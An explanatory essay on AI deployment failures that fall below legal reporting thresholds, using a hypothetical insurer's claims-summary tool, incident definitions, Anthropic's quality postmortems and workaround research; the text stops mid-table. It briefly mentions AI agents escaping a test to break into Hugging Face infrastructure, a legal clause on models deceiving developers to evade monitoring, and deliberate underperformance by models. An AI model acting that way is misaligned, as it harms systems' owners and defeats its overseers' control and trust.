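# Institutional memory for AI deployment failures too small to report

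## What counts as a reportable AI incident and what falls below the line

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system harms people, property or the environment, or comes close to doing so. Volunteers and researchers have kept public lists of such events since about 2018, and more recently governments have begun requiring companies to report some of them. The lists and laws use different definitions of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that some cover only harm that has happened, while others also cover harm that could have happened.

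A *reportable incident* is an event that a law or rule requires someone to report to an authority. A *sub-threshold failure* is a failure of a deployed AI system that no law or rule requires anyone to report. The line between them depends on the place, the kind of system and, at the moment, the date. Many failures fall below it without producing anything a regulator or newspaper would recognise as an event. For example, a tool may perform worse than its owners believe, staff may stop relying on it, or the organisation may abandon it after a few months.

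### An insurer and its summaries

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model, such as a large language model, that many organisations use for many tasks. The *provider* is the company that develops a model or an AI system and supplies it to others. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

A hypothetical insurer's claims department uses a general-purpose model to summarise long, untidy files of letters, invoices and assessors' notes. Claims handlers read the summaries and decide what to pay. Each month the department checks 100 summaries against the files for material omissions, meaning missing facts that could have changed the decision, such as an earlier claim for the same roof or a second doctor's report. At first 4% of summaries have one. Then the provider updates the model and the share rises to 6%, which triggers no alert. A few handlers find that summaries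 have misled them and quietly start rereading the files, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. After nine months the department drops the tool without recording why.

The insurer is the deployer. The provider has never seen a claim file and doesn't know that its update worsened performance on this task. Both EU and California law put the main duty to report on providers, but the people who noticed the omissions work for the deployer.

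### The European definition, and whether it applies yet

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
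- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "directly or indirectly" allow a long causal chain, but it must end in harm. Near misses do not count, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

Article 73 of the Act gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other incident that meets the Act's definition. The duty covers only systems the Act classes as "high-risk". These are AI in regulated products, such as safety components, and systems in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

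It is not entirely clear whether Article 73 binds anyone in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement names Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter but not Article 73, which is elsewhere in the Act, so read literally, the reporting duty has applied since August. But the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and a duty on providers of high-risk systems is hard to apply until those rules do. The sensible reading is that reporting is postponed too. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when legislators struck the deal, listed incident reporting among the requirements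 for high-risk systems. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had still not published a final version by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The amended Act also has a grace period, under which a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This could matter a good deal for tools built on general-purpose models, since providers frequently update the underlying models and somebody will have to decide whether such an update is a significant change in design.

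One European reporting duty has applied since August 2025. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed in response.

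### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Three of the four clauses in its definition of a "critical safety incident" require harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The other clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

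The developer has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage.

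Even dramatic events can sit close to these lines. In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) take the case as evidence that the United States needs better information-sharing requirements. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that EU law made this event reportable but may not do the same for future ones. A failure as minor as a slightly worse summary of a claim file falls far below the threshold for reporting.

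### Definitions outside the law

Other definitions carry no legal duty but shape what the public record contains. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets many policy standards, defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual, not just potential, harm. Its list of harms resembles the EU's, but it also includes breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and it doesn't require harm to health or property to be serious.

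The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection, sets a lower threshold by defining an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a similar collection, also accepts potential harm, but its definition requires a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

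| Definition | Does it need realised harm? | Does the insurer's case meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | Yes, except for the clause on deceiving the developer | No |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes, though minor harm to health or property can count | Only if an omission cost a claimant something |
| AIID, "incident" | No | Arguably, if someone made it public |
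| AIAAIC, "incident" | No | No, since it was neither sudden nor public |

Under the European rules, the summariser is probably not high-risk. The closest heading in Annex III is access to essential services, and its insurance entry concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not claims handling. Even if the tool did fall within the category, the harm would have to be serious, and a household that receives a few hundred euros too little for a water-damaged floor has not suffered serious harm to property. The incident could plausibly be reportable only under the clause on fundamental rights. If the updated model dropped more facts from files with documents in a second language, and claimants from one ethnic group tended to get less as a result, that might amount to unlawful discrimination. But a monthly check that counts omissions without sorting them by claimant would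 not reveal this pattern.

The OECD definition makes this a closer call because it lacks the word "serious", so the underpaid household arguably counts. Some incidents under that definition may therefore have occurred in the weeks before the handlers started rereading, but nobody could identify them because a claim that went wrong through an unnoticed omission looks the same as one that went right.

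A handler who catches a missing doctor's report just before refusing a claim has witnessed a near harm event. In practice, the AIID will not record it, because the database works from published reports and no one will publish a report about it.

### From hazard to harm

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) drew on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries to set out four stages, up to and including harm. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet led to an event. It becomes a *situation* once the system meets an outside environment in which the condition matters. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a *harm event* is one that did. Wei and Heim reserve the word "incident" for near misses and harm events, and call hazards and situations "issues" or "flaws".

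At the insurer, the hazard is that the updated model leaves things out more often. The situation arises when a handler deciding a real claim opens a summary with a gap in it. It becomes a near miss if the handler goes back to the file and finds the missing fact in time, and a harm event if the handler trusts the summary and the claimant gets less than the policy promises. The European and OECD definitions cover only harm events, while the AIID's also covers near misses. California's clause on deception also applies before harm occurs, but only where the possible harm is enormous. None of these definitions covers a hazard that has not yet led to any event, so the rise from 4% to 6% is not in itself an incident, although every other insurer using the model would most like to know about it.

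Failures fall below the line for different reasons, and distinguishing these reasons matters because a method that captures one kind of failure can miss another entirely.

Sometimes a handler rereads the file and corrects the decision before it causes harm, and the claimant never learns that anything was wrong. This near miss provides useful information about the model and the handler's habits, but it is not reportable under the EU definition. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether events with unrealised harm should count as incidents.

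Sometimes the harm is small, or spread over so many people that no single case stands out. A rise of two percentage points means 20 more defective summaries in every thousand. Perhaps most change nothing, and a handful shift a payment by a modest sum. The same update also reached every other organisation that uses the model, so the total harm could be large without any one deployer having had anything it would call an incident. The definitions give no rule for adding this up. Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count harm from one model when it falls across many people or deployments, but they do not have an answer. They add that providers and deployers may be unable to detect diffuse effects at all, which leaves detection to the people affected. An underpaid claimant is poorly placed to report anything, having no reason to suspect that a language model read the file first. Automated monitoring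 has gaps even for ordinary technical trouble. In a study they cite of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Sometimes the system fails to help. Once the handlers reread every file, the omissions may do no harm, but the department is paying for a tool that saves no time and adds a step to the handlers' old job. This failure falls outside the scale from hazard to harm event because it isn't leading to anyone being hurt. The insurer has lost a benefit it expected, and none of the definitions treats a missing benefit as a harm, even though this failure ended the project.

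One defect produced all of these in nine months. An investigator in the second month might have found underpaid claims. By the sixth month, the same investigator would have found near misses and much wasted effort, although the model had not improved.

### What the public databases hold

The AIID should be the natural place for a deployer to learn from other people's failures. Sean McGregor started it and modeled it on aviation safety databases, where investigators record detailed findings so that the whole industry can avoid repeating a mistake. Its intended readers are corporate product managers, risk officers and engineers, the sort of people who bought the insurer's tool. Members of the public submit reports through a web form, and editors review them. AIAAIC works much the same way. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, crawls the web for media reports of incidents and classifies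 them.

All three depend on publicity, mostly from the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the AIID as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Typical entries include Tesla crashes and deepfake scams. Others concern patrol robots that drove off homeless people and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Journalists thought each of these worth a story, but they do not write about claims summaries that get a little worse, so sub-threshold failures are unlikely to be included. The AIID also cannot show how common any failure is, because nobody knows how many uses of AI went by without incident.

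The entries that do get in rely on news reports, which rarely contain enough technical detail for another organisation to avoid the same mistake, a criticism that Richards and colleagues accept. The AIID's editors have tried to fill the gap by collecting responses from the companies that built or ran the system, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity. Since that effort began, only 5.8% of new incidents have received a response, and Richards and colleagues found 48 incidents with one in the whole database. A direct public acknowledgement of the incident counts as a response, even if it doesn't explain what went wrong or what will change, so the number of entries in which the responsible company explains the cause must be smaller.

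A 2022 study by Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, organisational and cultural as well as technological, in the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae could do this because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no such investigation behind them. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database has fallen short of its original purpose but is valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react when AI causes harm. They make a good case for that, but a record of reactions will not help a claims department choose a summariser.

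Wei and Heim attribute much of the problem to low buy-in. Most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society rather than the companies that hold the information. They contrast it with a US directory of dam incidents, which draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Eight of the nine industries they studied have reporting systems beyond such independent databases.

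Official reporting will not fill the gap soon. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests. The reports go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027. The reports will cover only critical safety incidents at frontier developers. A second insurer has nowhere to check whether the same update damaged anyone else's claim summaries.

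## Quiet underperformance

*Quiet underperformance* means that a system does worse than its owners believe, with no single event that draws attention to the problem. The term excludes tools that everyone knows are mediocre, because the people paying for them have decided to put up with them. It also excludes outages, because somebody will log them. Quiet underperformance can last for months, often because it is nobody's job to check whether the system works as well as its owners believe.

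### Worse than what?

An owner can compare a system's performance with what its supplier or business case promised, with its performance last month, or with how the work would go without AI. A system can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another in the same week.

Suppose the insurer's business case allowed for a material omission in up to 5% of summaries, and that handlers who read the files unaided overlook a material fact in 8% of them, which is believable for long, untidy files. Before the update, the tool's omission rate was 4%, within the limit and better than unaided reading. The rate is now 6%, which is over the limit and worse than last month, but the department still misses less than it would without the tool.

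| Reference point | What the insurer needs on record | At 4% | At 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise (at most 5%) | A business case or contract with a number in it | Pass | Fail |
| Last month | Earlier checks, done in the same way | Pass | Fail |
| No AI (8%) | A check of handlers' unaided work | Pass | Pass |

If unaided handlers overlooked only 3%, the tool would have been worse than no AI from its first day, and the department would have spent months pleased with it because it met its target.

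The answer also depends on whether the insurer measures accuracy or speed. Once the handlers reread the files, fewer omissions reach a decision, and the department may be more accurate than it was without AI. But each claim takes longer than it did before the tool arrived, because the handler now reads both the summary and the file.

The right reference point depends on the purpose. An insurer deciding whether to keep the tool should care most about how the work would go without it. If it wants its money back, it needs to compare the tool's performance with what was promised. The comparison with last month gives the best early warning and is the only one the insurer can make from its own monthly checks. With 100 checks, though, the rise is from about four bad summaries to about six, which could easily be chance. The comparison with no AI is the easiest to lose, because nobody sampled the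 handlers' unaided work before the tool came, and once everyone uses the tool there is hardly any unaided work left to sample.

### Changes in the model and how it is served

When a deployer uses a model over the internet, the provider runs (or "serves") the model on computers it owns or rents. The provider can change the model, the software around it or the hardware without the deployer doing anything. Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of a period in which its Claude models' answers got worse.

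Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces a decline in response quality in August and early September 2025 to three bugs in how its models were served. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how traffic was spread across servers made it far more common, and it peaked at 16% on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared in the last week of August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this last bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

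The averages understate how much the problem affected some users. The routing was "sticky", so a person whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later ones sent there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two insurers using Sonnet 4 that August could have had quite different experiences, depending on where they bought access.

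Users noticed the decline first. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the routing bug began, and thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic had a record of the change but no established way to compare it with the complaints.

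Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck that Anthropic apparently lacked unit tests, which check small pieces of code individually, and that its plan mostly called for more evaluations.

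A second decline followed in spring 2026, and ordinary testing did not prevent it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, again describes three causes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The fix came on 10 April.
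- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25. In combination with other changes this made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

Only the middle change was a bug. Anthropic reduced reasoning as a deliberate trade-off and explained this to users in a dialog box, and most stayed on the new default. Even a change the provider announces can cause quiet underperformance if the people affected don't connect it with the quality of their own work.

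Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual ones, and neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and tests of the whole product. Finding its cause took more than a week, partly because two unrelated internal experiments complicated the search. The instruction on length went through several weeks of testing without a visible drop in performance. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

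Anthropic could confirm immediately that the fault was not in serving, perhaps partly because of the work it did after the 2025 episode. Still, the two episodes show that a provider with every reason to look, and far more data than any deployer, can take weeks to find a decline that its customers have already noticed. Anthropic wrote both accounts itself, and two episodes at one company are no basis for estimating how often such declines happen elsewhere.

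The insurer would be worse placed. Users of Claude Code are mostly programmers, who find out quickly when code doesn't run and complain in public. A claims handler gets no error message when a summary leaves out a doctor's report. The provider's tests are unlikely to include claim files, so an update could pass all of them, and even be a better model overall, but still raise omissions from 4% to 6%. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each release because every model behaves a little differently, whereas the insurer wrote its instructions for the old model and has not changed them since.

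People also raise many of the alarms at other companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding from Yan and colleagues (2025) that humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. If anything, that figure makes detection as a whole look better than it is, because it covers only incidents that a person or a monitor reported. The failures that both missed are likely to include many like the insurer's, in which the service responds on time, returns no error and leaves something out.

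A model may also do worse work than it is capable of. Researchers have shown that they can make models do this on some kinds of task and not on others.

### Changes in the inputs

The insurer could see the same rise with no change to the model. Suppose the tool makes a material omission in 2% of summaries of short files, such as a broken window with one invoice, and in 10% of summaries of long files, such as an injury claim with three years of letters. If three quarters of the files are short, the overall rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. If an icy winter then brings more injury claims, so that half the files are long, the rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, although the tool is as good as before on each kind of file.

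People who have never heard of the tool can also change its inputs. A firm of assessors might switch from typed notes to scanned handwriting, or another department might start attaching whole email threads to the file.

The update caused the rise at the insurer, but the monthly check could not have shown this because it counts omissions without recording the type of file. The department could have kept a fixed set of old files and summarised them again each month. If the omission rate holds steady on the old files but climbs on new ones, the files have changed, and complaining to the provider will achieve nothing. If both rates climb, the cause is probably the model or the way the provider serves it.

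### Reviewers who come to trust the output

Deployers usually answer such worries by pointing out that a person checks the output. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures in deployed AI "degrade correction", meaning they weaken the people and procedures that would otherwise have caught them.

In Kasneci and Kasneci's account, a system gradually earns trust by being right often enough, and each good result makes the next check feel less worthwhile. Its mistakes are as fluent as its correct answers, so nothing in the text prompts a second look. Kasneci and Kasneci call the outcome *calibration debt*, a growing gap between how far people rely on a system and how far independent evidence would justify relying on it. Serious failures may be too rare to close the gap. Under pressure of work, reviewers start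 to confirm outputs instead of checking them, and an organisation can end up with what Kasneci and Kasneci call "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer signs off each case but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it independently.

Relying on users to log errors can make a worsening system look like an improving one. Suppose an insurer asks its handlers to log every material omission they find in AI-generated summaries of files. In the first month, they open the files behind half of the summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, 40 have a material omission, and the handlers log 20. Some months later, the model has got worse and 60 summaries in 1,000 have an omission. But the handlers have come to trust the tool and open only one file in five, so they log only 12. A manager reading the log would conclude that omissions had fallen by 40%, when they had risen by 50%. Handlers who distrust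 the tool can also distort the log, if they reread every file and correct the summaries without reporting the omissions.

Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework and no new data, so their article can't establish how common any of this is. They draw on earlier research in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and in which explanations did not reliably make users more discerning. This research gives decent support to the early steps of the argument. The claim that whole organisations lose the ability to notice their errors goes beyond that evidence and is, for now, a plausible hypothesis.

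If reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the system may be very good or the reviewers may not really be checking, and it's impossible to tell which from the approval rate alone. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The insurer could remove a material fact from ten summaries a month, see how many handlers notice, and step in before anyone makes a payment. A monthly check by someone outside the claims team, who compares summaries with files chosen at random, also avoids the problem, because the number of errors found doesn't depend on how suspicious the handlers are that month.

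### Measures that count activity

Managers often judge a tool by its output and usage counts, because software can collect these automatically. The insurer's software could count how many summaries it generated and how many handlers opened one. Both counts would look healthy after the update, even once handlers had stopped relying on the summaries they opened.

The best evidence on this comes from software development, because programmers' tools record nearly everything they do. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers using AI tools could write much more code than those without them, but releases of new software did not increase as much.

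Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, offer an explanation. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how work changed at firms that had just adopted them with how it changed over the same months at firms that had not. Both simple assistants and more autonomous agents made coding more productive, but the amount of software the firms produced did not rise as much. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it is added to the software. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

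Whether this is underperformance depends on the reference point. A firm that releases even slightly more software than it would have without AI has improved on that baseline. It falls short only if releases were expected to follow the sharp rise in the amount of code. That expectation is common enough, though, and people may set budgets based on it. The same pattern applies to claims handling. A tool can speed up one stage of a job and add work to the next, and measuring only the first stage will miss the extra work.

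### Asking the people who use it

If automatic counts mislead, an owner might ask staff whether the tool helps. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can answer that question. They work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task. Most of those who used AI worked in Cursor, an AI code editor, with versions of Claude from early 2025.

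Beforehand, the programmers predicted that being allowed to use AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

Two details of the design strengthen this as evidence about self-assessment. The programmers themselves recorded how long each task took, so their own records contradicted their overall impression. They also didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. A programmer who cared only about speed and always knew when AI would save time should not have been slower when it was allowed. The slowdown suggests that they repeatedly misjudged when AI would save time, although some may have accepted a slower route because it took less effort.

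It is much weaker evidence about what AI does for programmers now. It had only 16 programmers, the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, and the tools are nearly two years old. METR (2026) tried again from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had been in the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were dropping out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others would not take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too.

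People's estimates have meanwhile kept rising. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and found a median self-reported speed-up of threefold. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected a difference because AI makes it quick to build things that matter little to the project, such as an interactive dashboard. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

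Users can still be useful witnesses. They caught both of Anthropic's declines when its tests did not. They are probably better at noticing a decline than at estimating time saved because they can notice a decline by comparing two recent experiences, whereas estimating time saved requires a comparison with work they never did. An insurer could reasonably take handlers seriously when they complain that the tool has changed, but be wary of their estimates of how many minutes it saves.

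It is also becoming harder to run experiments that compare working with AI to working without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two models and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design is a good way to test whether an upgrade helps, and nobody has to work without AI, but for that reason it can't measure what either model adds to a person working alone.

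### Slow starts and learning costs

However, new tools often look bad at first, because people need time to learn what a tool is good for and an organisation may have to rearrange its work before the gains appear. An owner who counts every slow start as a failure will drop some tools just before they become useful. In METR's first trial, only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models in some form and METR gave basic training. The 16 programmers in that trial took 19% longer with AI, while the ten of them who came back for the second took 18% less time. Learning would produce this kind of change, but so would better tools, and so might a change in who took part or which tasks they chose to submit. The data can't separate these explanations. The gap between code and releases may likewise narrow as firms find better ways to review code.

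The objection is strong against comparisons with what was promised or with having no AI, at least in the first few months. It is much weaker against a comparison with last month, because results should improve as people learn, and a decline after a tool has settled down needs another explanation. The exception is a model update that changes how the tool behaves, since staff may have to relearn parts of it. Even then, relearning can't explain the insurer's rise from 4% to 6%, because the monthly check found it in the summaries themselves, before handlers' skill could have any effect.

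An owner can also use the learning period to excuse poor results, since they can always say that the benefits will come next quarter. That prediction becomes testable if the owner decides in advance which number should improve and by when. For the insurer, the obvious measure is the time between a handler opening a claim and deciding it, which most claims software records. If that time was no shorter in the fourth month than before the tool arrived, the department would have had good reason to ask the handlers what they were doing with the summaries.

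## Workarounds

A *workaround* is an unofficial way of getting work done when a tool does not suit it. The handlers at the insurer, for example, were rereading the files. Many workarounds protect customers from the tool's mistakes, which is partly why managers can go months without learning about those mistakes.

### Telling workarounds from other behaviour

*Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviews 84 papers on information systems and finds that researchers have used "workaround" for quite different things. It proposes limiting the term to cases where something blocks the method that management or the software's designers prescribed for a task, and people deliberately reach the same goal another way without removing the obstacle.

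By this definition, a handler who opens the wrong file has made an error, because the act is unintentional. A handler who uses the tool to snoop on a neighbour's claim is misusing it, and one who feeds it blank pages to make it fail is sabotaging it. The department has no official route to either of these goals. A planned adaptation changes the official route, for instance when the department rewrites its procedure so that everyone reads the medical reports first. A manager's approval doesn't change the route, and Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk still call an approved workaround a workaround if the fault remains.

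*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) uses a broader definition that includes changes made for personal goals, even fraudulent ones. In one example, insurance call centre software often requires certain details before it will give a quote, so staff type in dummy data to get the caller a price, which leaves the insurer with bad customer records.

Definitions can change a statistic a great deal. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* cites a 2026 survey of 2,400 workers in which 29% admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. The survey counted ignoring guidelines and refusing training as sabotage, along with deliberately skewing performance data, so a handler who broke a rule against rereading files would count as a saboteur.

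Some cases at the insurer are harder to classify:

- **Rereading every file the AI has summarised.** This fits the narrow definition. The handler is supposed to decide from the summary, the omissions get in the way, and reading the file leads to the same goal, a correct decision. If the procedure already required handlers to read the file, rereading would just be the job.
- **Keeping a private prompt that fixes a known fault.** Suppose a handler notices that the tool skips earlier claims and keeps a sentence that tells it to list them. This is a workaround, because everyone else still has the fault. It becomes a planned adaptation once the department adds the sentence to the standard instructions.
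- **Using an unapproved model because the approved one is worse.** This is a workaround and a breach of policy at the same time. If the handler has never tried the approved model and simply likes another one, it is only a breach, and the tool's owner can learn nothing from it about the approved model.
- **Approving output unread.** The point of the check is to catch mistakes, and a reviewer who signs without reading has given up on that goal, so the narrow definition excludes it. But a reviewer with 200 summaries and time for 50 does face a block. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, count a nurse who confirms a colleague's high-risk medicine without looking at it.

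It seems better to keep unread approval separate from rereading, because only rereading catches the tool's mistakes. Unread approval may also be common. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) reports that 58% of employees have relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, though relying on output is broader than formally approving it.

### Fixing the problem at hand

The best-known evidence on how workarounds stop an organisation from learning comes from hospitals. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) report 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for good nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors (someone did a task wrongly or needlessly) and 166 were problems (a nurse lacked something the task required, or something got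 in the way).

For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient, which Tucker and Edmondson call *first-order problem solving*. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift and took several sets from another unit, which may then have run short itself. In *second-order problem solving*, the person also acts on the cause. Tucker and Edmondson set a low bar for this, counting anything that drew attention to the problem, such as a phone call to the unit responsible, but only 7% of responses met it.

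Nine of the ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay to finish their work, so these nurses were hardly careless. But the hospitals valued people who handled problems alone, staffed their units too tightly for anyone to investigate causes, and kept managers away from daily work in the name of empowerment. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to deal with disruptions themselves, and most found it satisfying to get past an obstacle. Dealing with disruptions took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift. "There's no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures," Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002).

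The 7% amounts to about a dozen cases, and a third of the observation took place at one small hospital, so the exact split is uncertain. But the split is so lopsided that a fair amount of error would not change the conclusion. Hospitals with worse reputations might well do no better.

A claims handler who notices that a doctor's report is missing from an AI summary and goes back to the file is doing first-order problem solving, which fixes the immediate problem but not its cause. Telling the tool's owner would be second-order problem solving, but nobody has set aside the few minutes it takes. A handler who doesn't notice the omission can't report it. Tucker and Edmondson warn that managers who hear of no problems are more likely to be absent or unreceptive than to have no problems.

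### Workarounds to a single technology

Koppel and colleagues studied barcode systems for giving medicines at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the system warns of a mismatch. The researchers found 15 types of workaround. Seven involved skipping a step, one involved doing the steps in the wrong order, and seven involved adding or altering a step. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their own belts, and scanned those instead of the wristband.

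These workarounds had 31 probable causes: 12 organisational, 11 technical, three related to the task, three to the surroundings and two to the patient. Staff could not scan some medicines because a label reminding them to scan the barcode covered it. Batteries died, wristbands got wet or chewed, and some computer carts did not fit through the door.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medicines they gave and 4.2% of the patient checks in one month of records from four of the hospitals. Koppel and colleagues judged none of the workarounds malicious. Some were sensible, such as letting a patient sleep, but others created a risk that a patient would get the wrong drug. The system was still worth having, because over a later year about 23,800 alerts at those four hospitals apparently led nurses to change what they were about to do.

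### Unapproved AI at work

Surveys of unapproved AI use, often called "shadow AI", mostly come from companies with something to sell. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people that the University of Melbourne ran with the consulting firm KPMG. MarketingProfs covers a survey by the security news site Cybernews. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers one by the computer maker Lenovo. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* covers one that the research firm Sapio carried out for the security company BlackFog.

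| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
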